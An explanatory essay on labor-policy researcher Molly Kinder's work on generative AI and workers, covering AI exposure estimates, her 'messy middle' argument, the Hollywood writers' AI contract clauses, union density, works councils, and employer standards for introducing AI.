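# Molly Kinder on worker voice and labor policy for AI

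## Why Kinder says AI's effect on workers is a choice

Molly Kinder is an American labor-policy researcher who studies how generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, affects jobs. Until June 2026 she led a project on the subject at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Her central claim is that whether workers gain or lose depends on decisions made by employers, governments, AI developers and workers, not on the technology alone. Most of the workers whose jobs AI is likely to affect have no part in those decisions, and much of her work is about how they could take part. Worker voice is the usual name for any arrangement that lets workers influence decisions about their work, through a union or otherwise.

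Before studying AI, Kinder researched low-wage essential workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, chiefly in groceries and care, and argued that they deserved a living wage and safe conditions. According to *Molly Kinder*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), dozens of city and county governments cited that research when they ordered higher pay for frontline workers. She then spent three years studying generative AI. In *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, a Platformer interview from June 2026, she told the journalist Casey Newton that it was her last day at Brookings. She was leaving to start an organization devoted to the AI transition because she thought the field had plenty of analysis but very few answers. She did not yet give the organization's name or plan.

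### What the 2024 report measured

*Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, October 2024) is the source of the figures most often associated with Kinder. It estimated how much of American work GPT-4 could speed up. Those figures are now out of date, because far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

They rest on a measure called exposure, the share of a job's tasks whose time generative AI could cut by at least half. OpenAI supplied the ratings. Human annotators and GPT-4 went through thousands of tasks in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves, and judged how far a language model could help with each. Kinder and her co-authors used a midrange score, which assumes that a moderate amount of software will be built around the model. The working paper behind the data, by researchers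 at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, calculates that score by counting a task as one if the chatbot alone could halve the time, as a half if the saving would need extra software built on the model, and as zero otherwise. Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks. The chatbot alone could halve the time on three, extra software would be needed for four, and neither would halve the time on the other three. The clerk's exposure is 3 plus half of 4, divided by 10, or 50%.

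On this measure, more than 30% of all workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted, and about 85% could see at least a tenth disrupted. The most exposed fields were mostly well paid, such as computing, business and finance, engineering, and law. The large exception was office and administrative support, which employed nearly 19 million people, most of them women and many without a college degree. That is a big part of why 36% of women, compared with 25% of men, worked in occupations where AI could save half the time on tasks. Registered nurses and elementary school teachers were in the middle, with substantial time savings possible on about a third of their tasks, and manual jobs were near the bottom.

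Kinder and her colleagues listed the data's weaknesses. The ratings did not account for future improvements in AI models. They tended to overstate the effect on jobs, because they ignored legal risk, privacy and customers who would rather deal with a person. In some cases they understated it. A fashion model's listed tasks, such as posing and wearing costumes, look safe from a chatbot, but a retailer can generate images of models instead of hiring anyone. A high score did not mean that a job would disappear, and the ratings did not cover new occupations or the quality of the work that remains.

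Omidyar Network, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA funded the analysis and the wider project, and an OpenAI researcher provided data and advice. Three of the four funders sell AI or the chips it runs on, and OpenAI sells GPT-4, whose abilities it rated, so it would be fair to discount the exposure scores somewhat. The funding doesn't explain the recommendations as easily, since they include more power for unions and conditions on public money.

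### From exposure to choice

Kinder's argument starts from the fact that an exposure score doesn't distinguish between automation, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation, in which it helps the worker do it. A programmer's AI tool can find bugs, check for errors and teach new techniques. It can also write the code, and then the firm may want fewer programmers.

The employer is the first to decide how AI affects its workers. Most organizations will buy an AI model for their staff to use rather than build one. Kinder and colleagues call such an organization an "employer-deployer" and regard it as a key decision-maker. It decides which tasks to give to AI, whether workers who lose those tasks get other work, and who keeps the money saved.

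But outside pressures also shape employers' decisions. Companies that are publicly traded, or hope to be, face strong pressure from investors and competitors to use AI to cut labor costs. In 2024 there were few guidelines on how to deploy it fairly and almost no law on automation risk. Workers who can bargain could push the other way, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023, but unions are weakest in most of the industries where exposure is highest, which the report calls the "great mismatch." The report sums up the case for policy with the slogan "Technology is not destiny, but inaction is." Laws, public funding and labor organization can all change, and employers' decisions can change with them.

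The problem with the argument is that employers can choose as a group, but competition may leave any single employer with little real choice. Suppose two accounting firms compete for the same clients, and one uses software to replace five junior staff who each cost $60,000 a year. It saves up to $300,000 a year, less the price of the software, and can use the savings to lower its fees. The other firm may sincerely prefer to keep its juniors, but it can do so only while its partners accept lower profits or its clients pay higher fees, which may not be long.

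Kinder concedes much of this. The 2024 report explicitly describes the competitive pressure, and in a 2026 interview with Allison, in *What Deindustrialization Did to Men, AI May Do to Women*, Kinder agreed that companies need outside motivation because they are not set up to drive broad social change. The business case offers a partial answer, since involving workers in a new technology often makes it work better, and cutting staff fast is therefore not always the winning strategy. This argument helps workers who have knowledge the software lacks, but it does little for a junior analyst whose output the software can match.

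If the objection is right, though, it weakens the case for voluntary restraint much more than it weakens Kinder's wider thesis. A rule that binds both accounting firms removes the advantage of moving first. The screenwriters' contract did this by covering all the major studios, so no studio that signed could undercut another by ignoring it. Common rules may mean that clients pay more, and work that can move abroad may go where the rules don't apply. Still, the choice Kinder describes is mostly a collective one, and her case is stronger when read that way.

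### The messy middle

By 2026 Kinder had shifted her emphasis to how a country chooses to manage the losses from AI. She told Newton that AI was moving faster than she had thought three years earlier, and that anyone who can do their job "locked in a closet with a computer" will probably be in trouble eventually. That makes it harder to hope that employers will mostly choose to augment workers.

Kinder made this argument in a May 2026 essay adapted from a memo to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She distinguishes three "realities", a framing she credits to her colleague Palak Shah. Reality 1 is the present, in which AI is everywhere and the overall job figures are mostly fine. Reality 2, which she calls the messy middle, is a period of years, possibly decades, in which most jobs survive but losses accumulate in certain desirable ones. Reality 3 is the world many people in Silicon Valley expect,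 where AI and robots can do essentially all human work and the remaining problem is how to share the surplus. Kinder objects that technologists reason as if the country will jump from Reality 1 to Reality 3, which makes policy seem premature now and leaves little for it to do later except send out checks.

To show why Reality 3 may be some way off, she asks the reader to picture an airport, with its pilots, gate agents calming passengers after a cancellation, baggage handlers, cooks, security screeners, wheelchair attendants, and someone who unclogs a toilet at two in the morning. She thinks some of those jobs will be gone in five or ten years, but not most, and that the same holds for hospitals, building sites and hair salons. This is an intuition, not a forecast, and she says she could be wrong. Quick progress in robotics would prove it wrong. But even if machines could staff the whole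 terminal by 2036, that would still leave a messy middle of ten years of partial automation to get through.

Kinder illustrates what happens in the meantime with a law firm that has only partners. A large firm has many junior lawyers below its partners who do research, document review and first drafts, the tasks AI does best. The firm could keep its partners, raise the profit of each, and stop hiring most of the junior lawyers who would have spent ten years learning to replace the partners.

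The counter-argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient use of coal led to more coal being burned. If AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that firms need as many lawyers as before. Kinder grants that this has happened in some industries but says it doesn't always. She also acknowledges that she infers her own prediction from a mechanism, AI substituting for mental work that earlier computers complemented, and not yet from measurements. The law firm example therefore shows what could happen to one kind of business, but nobody knows how many businesses are of that kind.

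The pattern reverses the one she studied during the pandemic. In 2020, people who could work from a laptop were safe, while nurses, grocery clerks and delivery drivers were at risk. Now the laptop jobs are exposed to AI, and society still cannot run without the other workers. This is one reason she opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, during this period.

### The comparison with lost factory jobs

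Kinder thinks limited job losses could do great damage because of what happened during deindustrialization. By her calculation, the United States lost roughly 8 million manufacturing jobs over about three decades. The economy added more than five times as many jobs in other sectors over the same period, and consumers got cheaper goods. The averages looked good, but the men who had lost stable, unionized jobs often found only lower-paid service work, and their towns suffered addiction, family breakdown and early deaths. She thinks this was one cause, though not the only one, of the populist politics that followed.

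She expects a similar blow to knowledge workers (people in professional, managerial and technical jobs done mostly at a computer) to be worse in several ways. There are more of them than there ever were factory workers. They could also lose a larger share of their pay. In her illustrative figures, going from a $250,000 job to a $50,000 one is a cut of 80%, while leaving a $60,000 factory job for a $35,000 warehouse job is a cut of about 42%. Many borrowed heavily for their degrees. They also live near the people who write the laws, so she predicts an immediate political reaction, whereas factory towns waited thirty years for one.

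Kinder's essay uses two people she met as examples of these workers. One was a senior official at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, who earned about $200,000 until the government dismantled the agency. The best alternative she had found was teaching, at about $80,000. The other was a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties who had also earned about $200,000 and was now making $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. Kinder says plainly that AI caused neither job loss. The stories are evidence about how hard it is for specialized, older professionals to find comparable jobs, but not about how many will have to look for them.

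The comparison with factory losses is weaker than Kinder allows in one respect. Those losses were so destructive partly because they were local, with one plant closing and no other employer in town. Laid-off analysts in Washington or New York have degrees and many more employers within reach. Their closeness to power makes their anger politically potent, but it may also shorten their unemployment, unless AI is shrinking all the neighboring jobs at the same time, as Kinder thinks it might be.

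It perhaps fits better for a group the essay covers less. Kinder told Allison that generative AI could do to women with a high school education what deindustrialization did to men with the same education. She meant payroll clerks, legal secretaries, HR assistants and medical coders. A medical coder can earn almost $50,000 without a degree, often from home, while the obvious alternatives in retail, fast food or home care pay less and offer little chance to advance. These women live in communities of every size across the country, and unlike the consultants, they have no special access to lawmakers.

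New jobs, even in equal number and at equal pay, would not necessarily make up for the ones lost. Neely (2026), in *People are not interchangeable units in an AI workforce redesign (Molly Kinder)*, summarized a later essay by Kinder along with findings by the sociologist Jennie Brand: displaced workers suffer lasting harm to their wellbeing and family lives even when the new job pays the same, partly because they lose the relationships a career builds.

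### What the job figures show so far

Kinder co-wrote the best-known evidence against an emergency. In October 2025, she and three researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, published a study of the whole American labor market. It compared the pace of change since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the pace in the early years of the computer and the internet. In the podcast *Are students and workers ready for AI?* (Dews, Kinder and Winthrop, 2025), she explained that the pace was in line with those earlier periods and that there was no discernible disruption across the economy. The labor market for the youngest workers had changed more, but the researchers could not tell whether that change began before ChatGPT.

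Kinder compared the study to checking whether the house is on fire. A study of that sort can miss losses concentrated in one part of the labor market. A loss as large as deindustrialization, eight million jobs over thirty years, comes to about 270,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.16% of today's workforce of some 170 million. It could go on for years without standing out in the national totals. The study is evidence against the claim that AI had already upended the labor market by 2025, but it hardly bears on the messy middle, which is a claim about concentrated losses, most of them still to come.

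In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, also from June 2026, Newton cited two later figures specifically on exposed jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in May that employment fell 0.2% in 18 occupations considered exposed to AI and rose 0.8% everywhere else. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in the most exposed sectors was down about 1% since late 2022, with workers under 25 hit hardest, and that the cause was a lack of entry-level openings more than layoffs. A much larger number appeared in October. According to Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), Stanford economists using payroll data found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fields fell 16% in just over a year.

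Newton's guest, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, doubts that AI explains most of the trouble young people are having in the job market. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and hiring has weakened since. When applicants are plentiful, employers ask for more experience for the same job, and beginners lose out first. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with the rest does not fully separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because technology firms that depend on investors' money are exposed to both. Edwards believes that AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but she doubts that anyone will ever count them reliably. A 16% fall in so short a time would be hard to attribute to interest rates alone, but the figure by itself does not separate the two causes. In her 2026 interview with Allison,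 Kinder argued that AI had not been proved to be breaking the early career ladder, but that policymakers should prepare anyway.

### Tasks, jobs and whose jobs count

James Manyika of Google, another guest in Newton's series, has a different reason for calm. Newton's summary in Platformer is that automating a task is much easier than automating a job, so white-collar work should change slowly. Kinder accepts part of this. She does not expect AI to soon take over the fundraising, public speaking and partnership-building in her own work. She also accepts that people can move up to harder work as AI does the easier parts, and that lower prices can raise demand.

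Kinder replies that the argument describes today's AI. Doctors are glad to hand over note-taking, but they fear a system that gets good at diagnosis, where they feel they add the most. She added that for the first fifteen years of her career she mostly sat at a computer and typed. This second point seems to me the better one. A job survives automation because of the tasks left over, and senior people have more of those, so Manyika's distinction holds better for the partners in the law firm than for the associates. Even where a job survives, its pay may fall. Doctors have told Kinder of an untrained person performing an ultrasound with AI guidance, work that normally takes a year of training after high school and pays about $85,000.

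Edwards also told Platformer that some of the conversation about AI is "deeply, deeply classist", because it treats the loss of an office job as a catastrophe when the loss of other people's jobs never counted as one. She was talking about the AI industry and did not name Kinder. Kinder's years of work on grocery and care workers and her attention to women in clerical jobs are a fair defense against that charge. The messy middle essay is more open to it, since a good part of its urgency comes from how much consultants and lawyers earn and whom they know. Its prediction that lawmakers will respond faster to professionals than they did to factory workers may well be correct. But a response built around the loudest group could easily overlook payroll clerks, and millions of people out of work for reasons unrelated to AI already get little help. Edwards would start with those people and with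 what anyone without an income needs, regardless of who employed them.

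## How workers could bargain over AI, with and without unions

Kinder's main example of workers shaping AI is the contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023, which she described in the April 2024 Brookings case study *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents about 11,500 film and television writers. It negotiates with an alliance of more than 350 producers, including all the major studios, so one contract sets minimum pay and conditions across the industry. Such industry-wide bargaining, called sectoral bargaining, is rare in the United States.

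AI was not among the guild's priorities at the end of 2022, but then its members tried ChatGPT. By May 2023 the guild was proposing that AI could not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody could train AI on scripts the contract covered. The studios rejected all of this and offered an annual meeting to discuss technology. Kinder thinks this response was probably a mistake, because writers concluded that the studios had plans for AI in the near future. The strike began on May 2 and lasted 148 days, and Fortune (2023) reported that no issue resonated more during it than AI. Hollywood's actors also went on strike in July, which shut down more production. In September four studio chief executives joined the talks in person, and the guild and the studios reached a deal within days.

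### What the AI clauses permit and forbid

The AI rules are in Article 72 of the agreement, as WGA (2023) published it. In outline:

- AI is not a writer, and text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns pay and credit.
- A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft to work from, but it must disclose where the draft came from, and it must pay and credit the writer as if the draft did not exist.
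- A studio may not require a writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT. It may require AI software that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism detector.
- A writer may use AI only with the studio's consent. The resulting script still counts as the writer's own.
- Each studio must meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses AI and how it intends to.
- The contract does not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. Both sides reserve their legal rights.

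The rule on drafts gives writers most of their protection. When Kinder wrote, the minimum fee for an original high-budget screenplay was a little over $160,000, and the fee for a rewrite was just over a quarter of that. Without the rule, a studio could have generated a first draft with AI and hired a writer to revise it for about $40,000. The rule requires the studio to pay that writer the full screenplay fee, which eliminates the saving.

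Kinder therefore describes the contract as regulating AI, not banning it. A studio that pays writers the same whether or not it uses AI can't use it to cut their pay, but still has a reason to use it where it improves the script. Writers whose pay and credit are safe can experiment with the tools.

Her reading fits the text, but nothing in Article 72 stops a studio from filming an AI-generated script without hiring a writer at all. Copyright is a large part of the deterrent, because the U.S. Copyright Office holds that only human work can be copyrighted, and studios want to own their films. A year later, The A.V. Club thought copyright restrained the studios more than the contract did. Kinder counts the studios' and writers' shared interest in copyrightable scripts among the reasons the writers won. She also says that most workers in law, finance or customer service will have to bargain without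 such a shared interest.

### The 2026 contract

Guild members ratified a successor contract in April 2026 with 90% in favor (WGA, 2026). It runs until May 1, 2030, keeps all the AI protections of 2023 and adds one. A studio must now notify the guild if an outside company pays it for a license to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' scripts (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask to meet about the license, including any payment to writers. The studio doesn't have to agree to a payment, and it doesn't have to notify the guild about systems it trains for itself.

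According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*, the Writers Guild had decided that three years of progress in AI mostly did not call for stronger protections. Its one big concern was licensing, and talks on it stalled quickly. The studios cited the collapse of a $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI as proof that they had no serious licensing business yet.

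The protections are still in the contract, but it is harder to say whether studios have followed them. In 2025 Written By, the guild's magazine, reported that the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on such material. The guild has an interest in saying that its contract works, but it also had good reason to publicize any violation. It can only know what studios disclose and members report. New uses of AI also keep appearing. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of advice last updated in November, tells writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitch meetings, on the grounds that a transcript amounts to unpaid written work.

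The contract could not protect the number of jobs. Television writing jobs fell from 3,138 in the 2022–23 season to 1,819 in 2023–24, by the WGA's count. The guild attributed the drop to cord-cutting, a pullback in streaming series and the studios' slowness to settle the strike, not to AI, according to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes, WGA Says*. The loss of jobs weakened its bargaining position. The guild entered the 2026 talks needing money for a depleted health plan, and it accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three as part of the deal.

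In 2023, AI went from an afterthought to a strike issue in a few months, so four years is a long time to lock in rules about it. Writers may also have much less leverage by 2030. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, told Kinder that writers had to use their leverage while AI still couldn't replace them.

### The great mismatch and the law behind it

The larger problem with Hollywood as a model is that the industries most exposed to AI tend to have few union members. Kinder and colleagues reported that 10% of American workers belonged to a union in 2023. The figure was 6% in the private sector, about 1% in finance, and 32.5% in government. Education was the one exception they found, with medium exposure and substantially higher membership.

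Two years later, little had changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026) put membership at 1.5% in financial activities and 2.1% in professional and business services, which include law and accounting. JD Supra's *Union Membership Rate in U.S. Held Steady in 2025* gave 0.8% for banking and finance, defined more narrowly. Including workers who have a union contract but aren't members raises the private-sector rate only from 5.9% to 6.8%, according to CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*. In government, membership is 32.9% and coverage is 36.4%.

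American law makes these numbers matter more than they would elsewhere. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires a private employer to bargain only where a majority of a group of workers has chosen a union. Without a union, employees may still protest together about a new AI tool, and the employer may not fire them for it, but it doesn't have to negotiate with them. The act also leaves out supervisors, and the Supreme Court excluded managers in 1974. Managers' jobs are highly exposed to AI, so part of the mismatch would remain even after a very successful organizing drive.

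The National Labor Relations Act also limits a company's ability to set up its own staff council. To stop sham company unions, Congress forbade employers to dominate or support a labor organization, a term the act defines broadly enough to cover many committees that deal with management about pay or working conditions. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, applied the ban to committees that Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer, had set up to discuss matters such as pay and absenteeism. A bank can ask its tellers for ideas about AI, but it may well be breaking the law if it creates a council of tellers, writes the council's rules and negotiates with it over their jobs.

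Even where there is a union, an employer's duty to bargain has limits. The law on AI is less settled than Kinder suggests, however. She writes that the studios were legally entitled to refuse to discuss AI because federal law treats technology as management's business. But employers must bargain over pay and working conditions, including the effects of their business decisions on workers. When the Supreme Court ruled in *First National Maintenance* (1981) that a firm need not bargain over closing part of its business, it expressly left automation undecided. Much of Article 72 concerns pay and credit, which are ordinary subjects of bargaining. A union that frames its AI demands around such subjects has a stronger legal claim to bargain than one that asks for a veto over software.

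### Voice without a union contract

Kinder and her co-authors point to several other arrangements. The closest to sectoral bargaining is California's Fast Food Council, created under a 2023 state law. Its nine voting members are a chair from the public and two representatives each for the industry, franchise owners, employees and employee advocates. It can raise the minimum wage in large fast-food chains each year within a legal cap. It can also propose other standards, which take effect only if state agencies adopt them. Its rules bind employers whether or not their workers have a union, which is what workers exposed to AI need. But the council has no mandate on AI, and its design would be hard to apply to payroll clerks or legal secretaries. Nearly all fast-food cooks work in one industry, while these office workers are scattered among thousands of employers in many industries, so a council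 for them would probably have to cover an occupation instead.

During the pandemic, Los Angeles set up public health councils of frontline workers in sectors where COVID-19 was spreading fast. Members could meet management, check that the workplace was following health orders, and report problems directly to health officials. They didn't need a union to do this, but they could only help enforce the orders, not write rules themselves. A similar council for AI would need some law to enforce, and in 2024 Kinder and her colleagues found almost none on automation.

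Works councils in Europe have more power. Employees elect a works council at their own workplace, and it is separate from the union. In Germany, any workplace with at least five employees can have one at the employer's expense, though many small firms don't. The employer must inform the council early about new technology and needs its consent for systems that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, including much AI software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation panel decides. The council has less say over job cuts. It can negotiate compensation for the people affected and delay the plan during talks, but it can't veto the decision or call a strike. Kinder wants American law to allow something similar. She acknowledges that this would take legislation, and that reluctant employers would have to cooperate and some unions would have to change their position.

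Kinder heard that last obstacle firsthand in July 2025, when she interviewed Christy Hoffman for *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes, 2025). Hoffman leads UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions with more than 20 million workers. She began as a shop steward in a jet engine factory and helped negotiate its first clause on new technology in the early 1980s. She said she would never be persuaded that there should be alternatives to unions on AI, referring specifically to technology committees. Her first demand was that employers give notice before introducing AI. When she suggested three months at the World Economic Forum, an employer's representative from Germany replied that her company's works council would never accept so little. Hoffman also wanted consultation, the right to raise objections, severance pay high enough to discourage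 layoffs, and incentives to retrain staff or shorten the working week instead.

Kinder said that more than 95% of American workers in the jobs AI will change most have no union, and no works council to take its place. She pressed Hoffman on how workers could adopt AI on good terms and gave the example of teachers, who she said were leading the way in their profession. The two agree that workers should be involved before the employer has decided how to use AI. Both would remove the obstacles to unionizing, but in her 2024 writings Kinder is also open to nearly any form of worker voice that might reach the 95% sooner.

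A final option is to require companies seeking government grants or contracts to consult their workers about AI. This would not create a committee unless the requirement specified one, and the government would enforce it by threatening to withhold the money. Such conditions can reach non-union firms quickly, but only those that want the money, and a new administration can drop them. States also face legal limits. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, ruling that punishing them was a federal matter. A state has more freedom when the condition serves the particular project it is paying for.

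### Whether voice changes outcomes

A contract clause on AI can be enforced outside Hollywood. In 2024, the union representing more than 270 journalists at POLITICO and its sister publication E&E News won a contract that requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before new AI tools materially change people's jobs. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the company then launched two tools without notice or bargaining. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention on the homepage with no human editing, and the other wrote reports for subscribers. An arbitrator found errors in the output of both and ruled that the company had broken the contract. This account comes from the union, which won the case, and it omits what the company had to do afterwards. The union announced the ruling in December 2025, more than a year after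 the August 2024 convention.

Hoffman's example is a Finnish bank whose union spent a year on workshops and training with staff before the bank brought in AI. The union told her that everyone was happy at the end, even though many jobs had changed dramatically. The case shows that consultation and adoption can go together, but not that consultation caused the good result. A bank willing to spend a year on workshops may have treated its staff well anyway, and there is no similar bank without a union to compare it with.

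Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, avoided that problem by comparing German stock corporations founded before and after a change in the law in August 1994. Until then, every stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The change dropped that rule for smaller corporations founded from then on, while older ones had to keep following it. The economists also used limited liability companies, which the change did not affect, to account for other differences between younger and older firms. Owners could not easily choose which side of the cutoff to be on, so the comparison comes much closer to an experiment.

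Firms with worker directors invested more and had more capital per worker. They outsourced less and shifted somewhat toward skilled staff. Having worker directors did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profitability. The higher investment is evidence against the old theory that owners invest less when workers have more power. But these findings come from firms where workers held a minority of board seats in an earlier era of technology, so they offer little direct evidence about a works council negotiating over a chatbot.

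A later review by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), is less encouraging about importing the German model. Across the studies they covered, formal worker representation had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. That fits the American evidence. The writers were offered only annual meetings until they went on strike, and the POLITICO journalists could take their employer to arbitration because they had a contract. A right to be consulted, without the power to strike or a contract to enforce, might improve how a company introduces AI but not change who keeps their job.

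### Newcomers, delay and early automation

Unions and works councils answer to people who already have jobs. An employer can promise them that nobody will lose a job to AI, and then stop hiring. Both sides may be content with that, while graduates, who have no part in the bargaining, have fewer jobs to apply for. This is a serious objection to relying on bargaining, because the early signs of AI's effect are mostly in entry-level hiring.

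The Hollywood record gives the objection some support. Between the two seasons the guild compared, lower-level television writing jobs fell by 46% and the most senior ones by 40%. AI wasn't the reason, but union minimums did not protect beginners. To shore up the health plan, the 2026 deal raises the earnings a writer needs for coverage from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027. This is hardest on people with little work. John August, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, told TheWrap that a staff writer's job in a ten-week writers' room would still qualify a writer for coverage.

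Contracts can protect newcomers if a union bargains for it. The rule on AI drafts will apply to a writer who sells a first screenplay in 2029 just as it does to a veteran. The 2023 deal also set minimum staffing for television shows, which keeps some junior places open. A bank workers' union could likewise bargain for a fixed number of trainee positions, but many unions won't use their leverage for people who can't yet vote in their elections.

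Employers more often complain that bargaining slows down useful technology. If a tool would save a company $1.2 million a year, giving 60 days' notice would cost it about $200,000, once. Waiting for a year of workshops would cost the full $1.2 million, and the tool may be out of date by the end. But Hoffman says German works councils can ultimately block a technology but rarely do, because they want it to succeed. The German board study also found more investment, which is evidence against the idea that worker representation generally holds technology back.

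The same finding is less reassuring about whether bargaining pushes firms to automate sooner. More capital per worker could mean better tools for the staff or machines in place of people the firm would have hired. Because worker directors did not raise wages, the study can't show how owners react when labor gets more expensive, and a union that wins large raises does make software cheaper by comparison. A company that expects its staff to organize also has a reason to automate before they do. A law requiring every employer to give workers the same notice, whether or not they have a union, would remove part of that incentive.

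## What Kinder asks of employers and AI developers

Most American workers have neither a union nor a works council, so what AI does to their jobs depends largely on what their employer thinks it owes them. Companies have long had models of good practice on pay, benefits, training and job security, and newer ratings, which investors and executives follow, score them on data privacy and environmental performance. In 2024 Kinder and colleagues found no comparable, agreed standard for employers bringing AI into their own employees' work.

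Kinder and her co-authors sketched what a standard might include. An employer would assess risks and opportunities, set goals centered on workers' prospects, involve workers in design and rollout, share productivity gains, and support workers who have to move to other work. They did not say how much of any of this would be enough.

### The standard in a claims office

Those phrases leave a lot open. For example, suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers at $70,000 each and is considering software that costs $400,000 a year. The software reads claim files, checks them against the policy and drafts the decision letter, so 80 handlers could do the work of 100.

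To assess the risks, the insurer would have to go through the handlers' tasks before signing the contract. It would need to know which tasks the software could take over, whose jobs consist mainly of those tasks, and how a wrongly refused claim would affect a customer. It would also have to tell the staff about the 20 surplus jobs.

The insurer's goal for workers has to be specific enough that the insurer could fail to meet it, such as a promise that no handler will lose a job to the software within two years. A promise to empower staff is too vague. The insurer could involve the handlers by letting them choose which tasks to hand over first, running the software alongside the handlers' own decisions for a few months, and giving them the power to postpone the launch if the software makes too many errors.

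Sharing the gains is harder to fund. Employing 20 fewer handlers would save the insurer $1.4 million a year, or $1 million after paying for the software. If it gave half of the $1 million to the remaining 80 handlers, each would get $6,250. It could instead keep all 100 on a four-day week at full pay, and they would process as many claims as before. But it would then save nothing on wages, so the software would leave it $400,000 a year worse off.

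Supporting the 20 handlers who are no longer needed could be cheaper than it sounds. If ten handlers a year leave voluntarily, the office shrinks to 80 in two years without a layoff. Paying the surplus staff until then would cost about $1.4 million in total, or one year's saving on wages. The insurer would also hire no beginners for two years, so part of the burden would fall on people who never worked there.

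Kinder has since put more weight on this last stage. In her June 2026 Platformer interview, she called for higher expectations of employers, both to keep staff and to try to find people new roles before laying them off. But in an October 2026 essay that Neely summarized, she criticized the habit of moving people from disappearing jobs into whatever jobs remain. She had interviewed dozens of recent graduates and clerical workers, and none wanted to retrain for a job in a data center. Neely, who advises companies, concludes that an employer should ask people what they want to do before it restructures. The insurer could offer all 20 handlers jobs in telephone sales and say it had supported them, but some of them probably chose claims work because they didn't want to sell anything.

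The closest thing to a standard that Kinder and her colleagues identified is the *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, a structured set of questions that employers and workers can use to assess an AI system's risks and look for solutions. The guidelines came from a task force launched in 2023 by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops voluntary principles for the technology. Kinder and her co-authors saw such voluntary efforts as a way to try out practices that could later inform regulation. That seems reasonable, but the guidelines don't set a standard that employers must meet, so the insurer could answer every question honestly and still dismiss 20 people.

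### What workers know that managers don't

Kinder and her co-authors base the business case for involving workers on research into technology rollouts and on the advantage Japanese manufacturers gained over American ones by treating workers as problem solvers. In the claims office, an experienced handler may know that one repair shop regularly bills for old damage, or that recently widowed customers often send incomplete forms. Software could get both kinds of claim wrong, and a manager who last handled a claim ten years ago might not notice. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* (2024) similarly argues that managers often struggle to understand problems on the workplace floor without independent feedback from staff.

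The fullest treatment of this argument for generative AI is *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, by Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues at MIT (2023). It draws on more than 50 interviews, most of them from the fall of 2023, with 22 AI experts, more than 20 business leaders, eight labor leaders and others. The researchers grouped the responses by theme. MIT published the paper in 2024 in a collection that it supported with seed grants, according to MIT Sloan.

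The paper sets out four stages at which workers can take part:

- defining the problem that the technology should solve;
- designing the technology and the work around it;
- training people to use it;
- making the transition fair for those whose jobs it affects.

Some of the companies left workers out of the first stage, so managers decided where to use AI and staff had a say only in how. Others gave a broad group of employees training or a trial version and collected their ideas. One startup at first worried that generative AI would be a distraction, but an internal hackathon there produced a generative AI tool for marketing. If the insurer consulted its claims handlers at the first stage, they might say that they lose far more time chasing hospitals for records than writing letters, which would mean that the software it is about to buy addresses the smaller problem.

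Interviews like these can show how companies make decisions and where they leave workers out, but not whether involving workers led to better results, because the researchers did not compare companies that involved workers with companies that didn't. The paper's evidence for that claim comes mostly from earlier research in fields such as health care, IT and manufacturing. The paper also does not list rank-and-file workers among the groups interviewed, so union leaders largely speak for them. A direct test would be to introduce the same software in similar offices, involve the staff in only half of them, and compare errors, pay and jobs a year or two later.

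People can know their own work thoroughly and still not know where a new tool will fail. In one experiment that Kochan and colleagues describe, consultants at a large firm did 40% better with generative AI on a product development task but 23% worse on a business problem. If they had known where the AI would mislead them, they could have ignored it there. The insurer should therefore learn much more from a few months of trial use than from a meeting.

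### Why firms would still need pressure

Even if involving workers is profitable, companies often don't do it unprompted, and one reason is time. Someone at a large AI developer told Kochan's team that "there's just no time" to design products with workers, because the company would not wait another six months to launch. Employers face similar competitive pressure. A smaller wage bill also shows up in their next accounts, while the cost of a bad rollout may take a year to appear.

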